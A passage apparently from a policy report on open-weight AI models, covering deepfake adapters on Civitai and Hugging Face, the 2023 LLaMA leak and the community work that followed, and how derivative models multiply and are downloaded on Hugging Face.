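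For a second count, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone used. Flux is an open-weight image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers judged that more than 2,000 of the variants were deepfake models, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Deepfake models made up 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 per cent of the Flux variants.

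The timing suggests that Stability AI's release in August 2022 did not by itself determine what followed. The first model with the "Celebrity" label appeared that November, when Civitai opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when another company released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Much of the growth therefore came two years after Stability AI's release.

These figures depend on uploaders labelling their models honestly, and they leave out anything people made but kept private. Download counts don't measure how many people used the adapters or how many images they made, since one person can download many adapters and one adapter can produce any number of images. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, so they could not say how realistic or sexual the results were. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". The true share meant for sexual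 images may be higher, because Civitai prohibited such images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to label their models vaguely.

### Runway removes version 1.5

The early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a huge index of images on the web. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that it included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn as well.

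Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, describing this as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. People had downloaded that version more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article was written by people who had been pressing the companies to explain why the model was still available. They called the removal a victory, but noted that Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of its derivatives.

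Software developers were probably the first to notice, because their programs looked for files on Runway's page and no longer found them. One of them, Nair, explained that programs with a saved copy would still work and that others could be pointed to a different repository. In *Change model repo id*, hysts, a Hugging Face employee, replaced Runway's address in one project's code with the address of a copy. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another user, ZXC172, posted an archive version and linked to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so a match means the copy is exact.

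Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, presumably from such copies. That is about half the figure IEEE Spectrum gave for the month before the removal. Some of the fall may be due to Runway's decision and some to newer models. Download counts also include programs that fetch a model automatically, so the fall doesn't measure how many people stopped using it.

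Stability AI added protections to the model in July 2023, but Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* notes that people who build applications can remove them or use an older version.

### Pressure from hosts and payment firms

Civitai long restricted the images on display more strictly than the models. Users could upload a model of a real person without that person's consent, provided the sample images were not suggestive. This changed in 2025, largely because payment companies objected. Civitai first stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. In May its card processor cut it off anyway, with card payments due to stop on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai also banned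 all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. But Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and users organised to save them. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That number is equal to roughly one-seventh of the 34,439 models the Oxford team had counted a few months earlier. Other copies surely existed elsewhere, but someone who wanted a particular model could no longer count on finding it by searching for a name on one well-known site.

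*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), the widest survey so far, searched eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026 for image models whose descriptions advertised anything that the major sites prohibit or restrict, from sexual content to copyrighted characters. It found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, and 95 per cent were adapters. About 41 per cent were copies that one site had made from another.

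Civitai tightened its general content rules on April 23, 2025. The next day, an archive site with no published content rules added 79 per cent of the surveyed models it took in that month, most of them from Civitai. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration. But the archive copies models itself, so a few people could have produced the surge without thousands of creators moving. New uploads to Civitai of models of the kind surveyed hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

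About 12 per cent of the models remained available through the archive after their original sites banned them. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this is a share of all the models they found, which would mean about 2,900 banned models were still available, or only of those on the archive, which would mean about 1,000. Their search could not find models that had disappeared everywhere, so neither figure shows how likely a banned model is to survive.

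Only 935 of the models in the survey offered the likeness of a real person. That is 97 per cent below the Oxford count, but the two counts are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a limited set of search words and Hawkins and colleagues counted everything under one label. Supply on Civitai has probably fallen, but nobody has repeated the Oxford count since the ban.

The archive relied on files stored at Hugging Face for about 2,100 of its models, and only 424 accounts had uploaded those files. Hugging Face could disrupt much of this supply by acting against a few hundred users, although those users could start again elsewhere.

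Many people who make such images never handle a model file, because they use a website that runs the model for them. The analysis firm Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had over 24 million visitors in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues, and many services of this kind run on open models. Wang and colleagues found two companies selling hosted access to 3,930 of the models in their survey. Courts, payment firms and hosting companies can shut down such a service even though they cannot recall the weights behind it. Its customers would then need another service or the skill to run a model themselves.

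Closing one site may still move the activity elsewhere more than it reduces it. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. Within a week a large deepfake site had closed after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other sites through September. It used other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much deepfake material people would have posted without these events. Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites. The study did not measure the total across the internet, which also depends on how much activity ended with the closed site. It also tracked images, which people can make with any tool. But it gives little reason to think that the law's passage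 deterred users of the remaining sites.

### The choice of base model

Thousands of people make adapters, but they build them on a few base models. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 57 per cent of the models that named their base used Illustrious or Pony, two families derived from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. Another 22 per cent used Stable Diffusion's first two generations.

Kamachee and colleagues found the same concentration in video. In their 2025 search of Civitai, one family of open-weight models accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos that they could link to one of the models they studied. They argue that developers can make abuse substantially harder, though not impossible, by filtering sexual material out of the training data and adding safeguards before publishing a model. Hawkins and colleagues also support filtering but expect less from it, because users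 can easily fine-tune a model after downloading it.

The disagreement is about how much effort it takes to restore what a developer has removed. Filtering will stop most casual users if undoing it takes skill and a large collection of images. But if one capable person can undo it and share the result as an adapter, the protection lasts only until that file circulates.

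## LLaMA, 2023: a restricted release, a leak and six weeks of follow-on work

When someone leaked Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Stability AI was about to publish the model anyway. About six months later, someone leaked LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Over the next six weeks, other people got LLaMA to run on laptops, trained it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and packaged it for people who don't write software. Most of them documented their work as they went, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the leak from the effects of what they added.

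### From an application form to a torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on most standard tests. This made LLaMA attractive to anyone with limited hardware. It could continue a text, but it had not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

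In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but only researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access. Meta would decide each application individually, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Successful applicants downloaded the weights from a link Meta sent them. Solaiman considers this arrangement, known as a gated download, unreliable.

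On March 3 someone posted LLaMA on 4chan as a torrent. Torrents let people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub.

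Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), described helping to spread the files. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but the pieces that had already arrived contained the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, apparently included by accident. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded the model directly from Meta, was experimenting with it within half an hour, and told everyone else how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes uploading a complete copy to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

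The following week, Meta asked websites to remove copies. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice from GitHub to one user, in which Meta called the files an unauthorised distribution of its property. That user's page went offline, but the torrents remained available. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility with openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had no plans to give up its open research practices.

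### The senators' quotation marks

On June 6 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the "leak" of LLaMA (the quotation marks are theirs). In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they argued that Meta's vetting seemed minimal and that the company should have known the model would spread. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

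They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used, and what it had done to stop recipients from sharing the files. They also asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines, either of which would have let researchers use the model without receiving the weights. They wanted answers by June 15.

There is little public evidence about how Meta vetted recipients. The Decoder cited many Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning, while Presser thought Meta had hand-picked the recipients. Neither account comes from anyone who ran the process.

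The senators' argument doesn't depend on careless vetting, however. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta sent the files to 1,000 people and that each independently had one chance in 1,000 of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If stricter checks halved each person's chance of leaking, the overall risk would still be about 39 per cent. Meta's distribution was wider and looser than OpenAI's, which shared GPT-2 with a few partners under contract. Presser expected that Meta could trace the leaker through the personal link, but doing so would not have retrieved the files.

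In this sense Meta had already mostly released LLaMA by deciding to distribute the weights widely. The licence still restricted large companies, which, unlike hobbyists, could not ignore its ban on commercial use without risking legal action. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that people who disregard good-faith restrictions make companies less willing to share models with researchers at all.

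In July 2023 Meta openly released a successor, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use it, which gives the senators' reading some support. The release doesn't prove that Meta welcomed the March leak, but the company clearly did not conclude from the leak that outsiders should never have its weights.

### Fitting the model onto a laptop

LLaMA disappointed many users of the leaked files at first, and some complained on Twitter that it wrote badly. Presser traced much of the trouble to Meta's sample code, whose default settings made the choice of each next word too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. With a few changes, the same weights produced a detailed autobiography of a *Star Trek* character. Biderman called hardware the main constraint on using LLaMA, since most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version.

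Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, removed much of that obstacle on March 10 with a program called *llama.cpp* (2023). Its aim was to run LLaMA on a MacBook by means of quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight bits make one byte, so the memory that 7 billion weights need is easy to work out:

- At 32 bits each: 7 billion × 4 bytes = 28 GB
- At 16 bits each: 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB
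- At 4 bits each: 7 billion × ½ byte = 3.5 GB

*Benchmarking quantized LLaMA-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023) gives the first of these figures as the memory needed to run the smallest LLaMA without quantisation. Most graphics cards have less memory than that, but an ordinary laptop has enough for the last figure.

Storing each weight in four bits loses precision, because four bits can represent only 16 different values. The program therefore divides the weights into small blocks and stores a separate scale for each block. Suppose the scale for one block is 0.02. A weight of 0.093 is closest to five steps of 0.02, so the program stores 5 and later reads it back as 0.10, an error of 0.007. Across billions of weights, these errors fall in both directions, and the model usually still works, though somewhat less well. The scales also take up space. *Open-source AI on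 low powered devices* reports that the smallest LLaMA shrank from 13 GB to 4 GB.

Gerganov wrote that he had written the program in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. Its output started out coherent but usually stopped making sense after 30 or 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The program was already fast, generating roughly 18 tokens a second in his sample run.

Others improved on this within days. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7-billion-parameter version on a laptop that night and the 13-billion version the next morning. Willison reported in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by March 13 LLaMA was running on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, or 43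 minutes for a 100-token paragraph. A day later somebody had an older phone producing a token every second. By then an installer called Dalai was also available and needed only two typed commands. In April Justine (2023), a volunteer on Gerganov's project, announced a change that loaded the weights 100 times faster and used half the memory.

The best-known account of these weeks is a memo by an unnamed Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* after someone shared it anonymously on Discord. The memo dates Gerganov's work to March 18, eight days late, and so places the Raspberry Pi run before the software that made it possible.

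### Instructions, adapters and conversation

On March 13 a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team used training examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and spent less than $600 in total. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that their model won 90 blind comparisons with text-davinci-003 and lost 89. The judges were the five student authors, and they tested only requests with no follow-up, so the near-tie is stronger evidence that the method worked than of how good Alpaca was.

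Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's data and training recipe but held back its weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They recognised that the recipe alone would show both researchers and bad actors what was feasible, and judged that releasing the data and code added little risk because the recipe was so simple. The company Replicate had trained its own copy by March 16, when Willison (2023) linked to its step-by-step instructions, so withholding the weights had delayed other people by about three days.

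Adapters made this kind of training even cheaper. According to the Google memo, the developer Eric Wang used one to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming graphics card. Later in March, *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) used a related method that trained only 1.2 million numbers, about one for every 5,800 weights in the smallest LLaMA. Training took an hour, and the method could also let the model answer questions about images.

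An adapter contains none of the original weights, so people could share one without also distributing Meta's files. Some researchers avoided distributing those files with fully fine-tuned models too, by publishing only the differences from LLaMA's weights. The download page for *Koala*, a chatbot from Berkeley, offered a file of this kind, which was useless without the original weights. This formally complied with Meta's licence, but anyone who could find a torrent could get the original weights.

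A team from several universities, working as LMSYS, made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and posted online. This added the ability to keep track of earlier turns in longer conversations. Training cost about $300. The Google memo dates Vicuna to March 19, but LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) is dated March 30.

The memo also reproduces a chart in which LLaMA scores 68, Alpaca 76 and Vicuna 92, against 100 for ChatGPT. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, explains that the memo's author took the chart from the Vicuna announcement and added labels showing one or two weeks between the models. The labelled chart seems to show open models closing most of the gap with ChatGPT in three weeks, though its scores are based on marks given by GPT-4, another OpenAI model. For each of 80 questions, LMSYS had GPT-4 mark Vicuna's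 answer and one rival's side by side, each out of ten. The totals were as follows.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Rival's score in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (13 billion) | 513 | 694 | 68 |
| Alpaca (13 billion) | 583 | 704 | 76 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 93 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 100 |

Vicuna's score of 92 is 638 divided by 693. GPT-4 did not compare LLaMA with ChatGPT directly, and LLaMA's 68 appears to come from chaining two comparisons: (513 ÷ 694) × (638 ÷ 693) ≈ 0.68. This method is shaky because Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with. GPT-4 was also poor at judging mathematics and code. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous tests, but the chart omits this caution. By June the group was also ranking chatbots by people's votes and had collected 42,000 of them, according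 to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).

### Packaged software and human judgments

Until late March, running one of these models meant typing commands and converting files. Nomic AI then released GPT4All, a chatbot built on LLaMA, with ready-made programs for Mac, Windows and Linux and a 3.9 GB quantised model. On March 29 Willison (2023) called it the easiest way to get a LLaMA-based chatbot on a personal computer. The memo's date of March 25 is again doubtful, since Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues were still collecting training data on March 26. GPT4All became more important as a source of models than as a model itself. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project grew from one chatbot into a collection of open software.

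Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) announced Koala on April 3. They asked about 100 people on Mechanical Turk to compare models' answers to 180 real questions from the internet, without knowing which model had written which. In more than half of the comparisons with ChatGPT, the judges preferred Koala or rated the two equal. Koala's training run cost less than $100.

The raters judged which answer was better, and ChatGPT kept a slight edge over Koala. They did not try to tell the two models apart, but the memo reports this result under a heading which claims that real people can't. The test also left out programming questions, which these raters could not assess reliably. Geng and colleagues warned that Koala made things up in a very confident tone, and suggested that small models may learn the confident style of larger ones before their accuracy. If so, raters who don't check facts will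 tend to overrate small models.

On April 15 the volunteer project OpenAssistant published a large open dataset recording which answers people prefer. Companies use such data to train a second model that predicts human ratings, then adjust the chatbot until its answers get higher predicted ratings. The data is expensive to collect, so companies often keep it to themselves, and it was still scarce outside a few laboratories. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. A few very active volunteers did a large share of the work, and most survey respondents were men, so the data may reflect a narrow set of tastes.

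Presser had predicted on March 6 that someone would use human feedback to turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT, probably within two years. OpenAssistant was released 40 days later. According to the memo, people chose its model over ChatGPT 48.3 per cent of the time.

### The Google memo's forecast

The memo concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI could win the race to build the best AI, because outsiders were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million. It predicted that cheap improvements to small models would accumulate faster than a large company could retrain a big one, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. It also predicted that open alternatives would eventually overtake OpenAI unless the company changed its approach.

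The memo shows how these weeks looked to one worried person inside Google, but it is poor evidence that the worry was justified. Patel and Ahmad confirmed that the document was authentic, but they and other researchers they asked disagreed with it. Its claims about quality rely on the GPT-4 scores and an inflated reading of the Koala test.

Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose software the open projects used, replied the next day. It agreed that the big companies' technical lead was eroding and thought that lead might have been overstated. But it said their advantages in business and resources "aren't going anywhere". The reply's author used ChatGPT regularly but knew hardly anyone who used Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which by then had its own chatbot. On this view, power lies with whoever can deliver a service people want, and having a good model is only part of that.

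Three and a half years later, the Stanford reply has held up better than the memo. The memo was right that capable models would run on personal machines. Willison (2026) ran one of China's open Qwen models at about 25 tokens a second with Gerganov's software in April, and in May Tao of Mac (2026) judged it entirely feasible to run a decently useful model on a laptop. But in the same post, Tao of Mac complains of a growing rift between people who can afford the hardware and people who can't, which fits poorly with the memo's picture of anyone tinkering for an evening.

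The best open models still trailed the closed ones by months in AISI's cyberattack tests in mid-2026. Having many separate contributors has also sometimes been a disadvantage. In March 2026, Gerganov explained why local models often work badly in coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Different groups develop the pieces of software between the user's request and the model's answer, and some piece is usually broken in a way that is hard to notice. A company that controls every piece can fix this more easily. Gerganov's team had joined Hugging Face a month earlier, partly to make the software easier for casual users.

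The memo also claimed that Meta had gained most from the leak, because outsiders were improving its design for free and it could use their work in its own products. If so, the leak that spread a capability to thousands of people also strengthened one of the largest companies in the industry.

### How much the leak did by itself

The case for treating March 3 as the decisive moment is strong. The leak has a specific date, nobody could reverse it, and many projects built on the same files. Presser said the largest language model previously open to the public had 20 billion weights; LLaMA's largest had 65 billion. Gerganov instructed users to obtain the original weights and put them in a folder, which only approved researchers could have done without the leak.

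The relative costs support the same conclusion. LMSYS put the training of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA at 135,000 GPU-hours. At Presser's quoted rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $270,000, or 900 times the $300 it cost to turn the model into Vicuna. Hobbyists could pay the $300 but could not have paid for the original training. Once the weights were available, many different people could have written an installer or a quantiser.

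Some of the most important work, however, did not need the leak. Stanford asked Meta for guidance about releasing Alpaca's weights and kept to the terms of the licence, which suggests that it had permission to use LLaMA. The other university teams could have applied for access too, so their work may have resulted from Meta's restricted release on February 24 rather than from the torrent a week later. OpenAssistant was already under way when Alpaca appeared, and its data could train models unrelated to LLaMA. At the end of March the chip company Cerebras published language models that it had trained from scratch. A company could afford $270,000 far more easily than a student could, so LLaMA was unlikely to remain the only model of its kind for long.

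The leaked files were also of little use on their own. The Verge compared LLaMA to an apartment block with plumbing and power but no doors or floors. The software an ordinary person could install at the end of March depended on the weights, Gerganov's program, Stanford's demonstration and Nomic's packaging, which no one had planned to combine.

Both arguments can be true if the leak mainly changed the timing. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July, so if it would have done so without the leak, the torrent gave the public weights of this quality at most four or five months early. That is uncertain, because by then Meta had seen outsiders do a lot of useful work on its model, which may have influenced its decision.

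### Misuse, feared and documented

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish soon warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Willison's warnings included romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

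The documented cases were few and minor. By June the senators could name two: people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public demo of Alpaca. The senators attributed the withdrawal to false and troubling answers. Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose. On either account, Stanford withdrew its own faulty service, and the case did not involve an attack using the model.

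The senators also reported that LLaMA would write a message asking for money from someone posing as a relative in trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do. This shows that the model could write such a message, but not that a fraudster had used it. Their letter notes that people had already misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for phishing and financial fraud, so LLaMA added only part of the total risk of such scams.

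Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom The Verge quoted in March, knew of no documented malicious use of any language model. They did not count students' cheating or error-filled journalism, because the people responsible did not intend harm. Their observation counts against the warnings, but it is weaker evidence about LLaMA than about ChatGPT, because OpenAI could search its own records for fraud, while Meta had no record of what a spammer did with LLaMA at home.

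## Hugging Face, 2022 to 2026: how derivatives of a few base models multiply

The people who adapted LLaMA in 2023 documented their work in blog posts, code and forum threads. For later models, the fullest public record is Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model for others to download. By August 2026 the site held 2.96 million public models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own data. Many are derivative models, and their pages often list the model they came from, so researchers can track what people build from a release long after its developer has finished with it.

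### Drawing a family tree

Each model on Hugging Face has a page with its files, metadata and usually a written description, or model card. Someone who uploads a derivative can tag it with the name of its parent and how the two are related. The derivative may be a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. Following these tags from child to parent produces a family tree.

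Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The base model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and one had far more offspring than the other. The whole tree contained 147 models across five generations. Subtracting the base model and its 18 children leaves 128, so 88 per cent of Granite's derivatives descended from those two fine-tunes. Outside developers made many of them.

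Some families on the site are nearly 40 generations deep, but most growth happens close to the base. The study's counts of fine-tuned models show this:

- Fine-tunes with a recorded parent: 191,072
- Those whose parent was also a fine-tune: 40,922, or 21 per cent
- Those whose parent and grandparent were both fine-tunes: 10,965, or 6 per cent

The families are also very wide. Laufer and colleagues counted about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent. Each pair involves two models, so the 191,072 fine-tunes have an average of roughly 1,250 siblings each. A few enormous families raise the average to that level, while most models on the site have no recorded children.

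These trees include only the relationships that uploaders chose to record, so they undercount derivatives. They also treat each size of a model as a separate family, even when one company released all the sizes on the same day, so they overcount independent families.

### What changes from parent to child

The uploader of a derivative chooses the licence shown on its page. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 parent–child pairs and found that the derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 15 per cent of them. Most of the changes were from the restrictive terms that companies such as Google and Meta write for their own models to standard licences that permit almost any use. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, prohibits sexually explicit content and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too. Gemma's descendants often carry the Apache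 or MIT licence instead, neither of which contains such a rule.

An uploader usually has no right to waive another company's terms, so some of these licence changes probably violate the original licence. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. A company that downloads a third-generation model may see only the permissive licence and not learn that a stricter one applied to a model it was derived from.

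Model cards also get shorter, with a parent's card averaging about twice the length of its child's. Around 30 per cent of derivatives have a card labelled as automatically generated. Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually including English.

The study found that two models derived from the same parent usually differ less from each other than either does from the parent. If people altered models at random, the siblings would differ more from each other. People who have probably never spoken to each other therefore tend to make the same changes to the same model. However, the study compared models' labels and descriptions, not their behaviour, and a fine-tune that lists only English may still write good French.

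### Who gets the downloads

The number of derivatives doesn't measure demand for them. The AI Wire reports that 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and that 1.5 per cent of models receive 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of these downloads. The team included Hugging Face staff and had access to the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For many comparisons they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because software automatically downloads old models many times without doing anything useful with them.

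Paid annotators read the documentation for 2,875 of the most popular models and recorded who had made each one and how. The shares of downloads changed as follows.

| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
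| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. Their share began to fall when Stable Diffusion gave hobbyists a model worth customising, and it was marginal by 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations received 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. Most of the rest went to individuals, whom the researchers did not assign to a country, and to online groups with no headquarters.

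Hugging Face (2026) gives a much higher Chinese share, 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. The two sources cover different periods and may also count automatic traffic and repackaged copies differently. Both show that China has overtaken the United States.

Some of the biggest gains went to groups that don't train models from scratch. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, specialise in converting other people's models into formats that run well on ordinary machines, and together they received over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. People who want to run one of the large models on an ordinary computer depend on whoever shrinks it.

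Derivatives received about two-fifths of the downloads in the annotated sample. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21 per cent of all downloads, models whose makers had continued the original general training for 16 per cent, and quantised models for 4 per cent. The share that went to derivatives of derivatives is less clear, because Longpre and colleagues put it at 7 per cent but the second-round methods they list add up to 16 per cent. On either figure, most downloads were of a base model or a direct derivative of one.

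### Downloads and use

Hugging Face's public counter treats any request for a file as a download, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the result "a very noisy metric". One small model that helps search engines compare sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, presumably most of them automatic.

Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and never contact Hugging Face again. Suppose such a company's copy answers 80,000 customers a day, and a student's program downloads a tiny model every night and deletes it. After a year, the company's model would have one download and about 29 million conversations, while the student's would have 365 downloads and no users.

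Download counts also leave out other hosting sites and the cloud services that run open models for paying customers. They don't record what anyone did with a model, so they can't measure benefit or misuse. Longpre and colleagues recommend them for following broad trends. Lambert and Brand found similar trends in the available usage data, including figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by many companies. Chinese models' share of the open-model text that OpenRouter handled rose from under 3 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months.

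### Capability added after release

Most derivatives are smaller, more specialised or easier to run than the original model. Others are better at a particular task, and people can also improve a model without changing its weights.

One way is to give the model tools. A program around the model detects requests in its output, such as a web search or a calculation, carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. A model that is bad at long division can then get the right answer from a calculator. A user can also improve the prompt by including worked examples or asking the model to solve a problem in steps. A third method is to generate many answers and pick the best. If a model solves a programming problem on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A program that tests the code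 can then find an answer that works.

These methods improve different skills by different amounts, which makes them hard to compare. In 2023 Tom Davidson, whose later work on a single Western AGI project appeared earlier, proposed a common scale with several co-authors. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computing used in training to get the same rise in score. Suppose that ten times as much training computing adds 15 points on some test, and that a new way of prompting adds 10.5 points with no training:

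Compute-equivalent gain = 10^(10.5/15) ≈ 5

The prompt then improves the model's result on that test as much as training it with five times the computing would. Davidson and co-authors applied this measure to published results and found that most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to increasing training computing by a factor of more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

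Those numbers are for the models and techniques of 2023. Each also applies to only one test, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic is not evidence of a gain in biology. Two techniques that each give a gain of 5 may not give a gain of 25 when combined. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their models before release, so outsiders can probably add less in the same way.

More recent examples come from companies, which report results on their own tasks. According to TBS Graduates' *How China’s open-source AI is quietly reshaping global tech*, Pinterest's chief technology officer said that open models the company had adapted in-house were about 30 per cent more accurate than leading ready-made alternatives and sometimes cost up to 90 per cent less. Anysphere, the American maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company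 Moonshot AI.

People can improve an open model without anyone outside noticing. Hugging Face's family trees don't record new prompts, programs that connect a model to a search engine, or fine-tunes that a company keeps to itself, so they may miss some of the changes that matter most. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes as a side effect.

### From adoption to dependence

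In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They compared these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

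In their foreword, the House chairmen write that removing earlier technologies took several years and cost taxpayers billions. About AI, they write that tracing a model's derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, instead reported a warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

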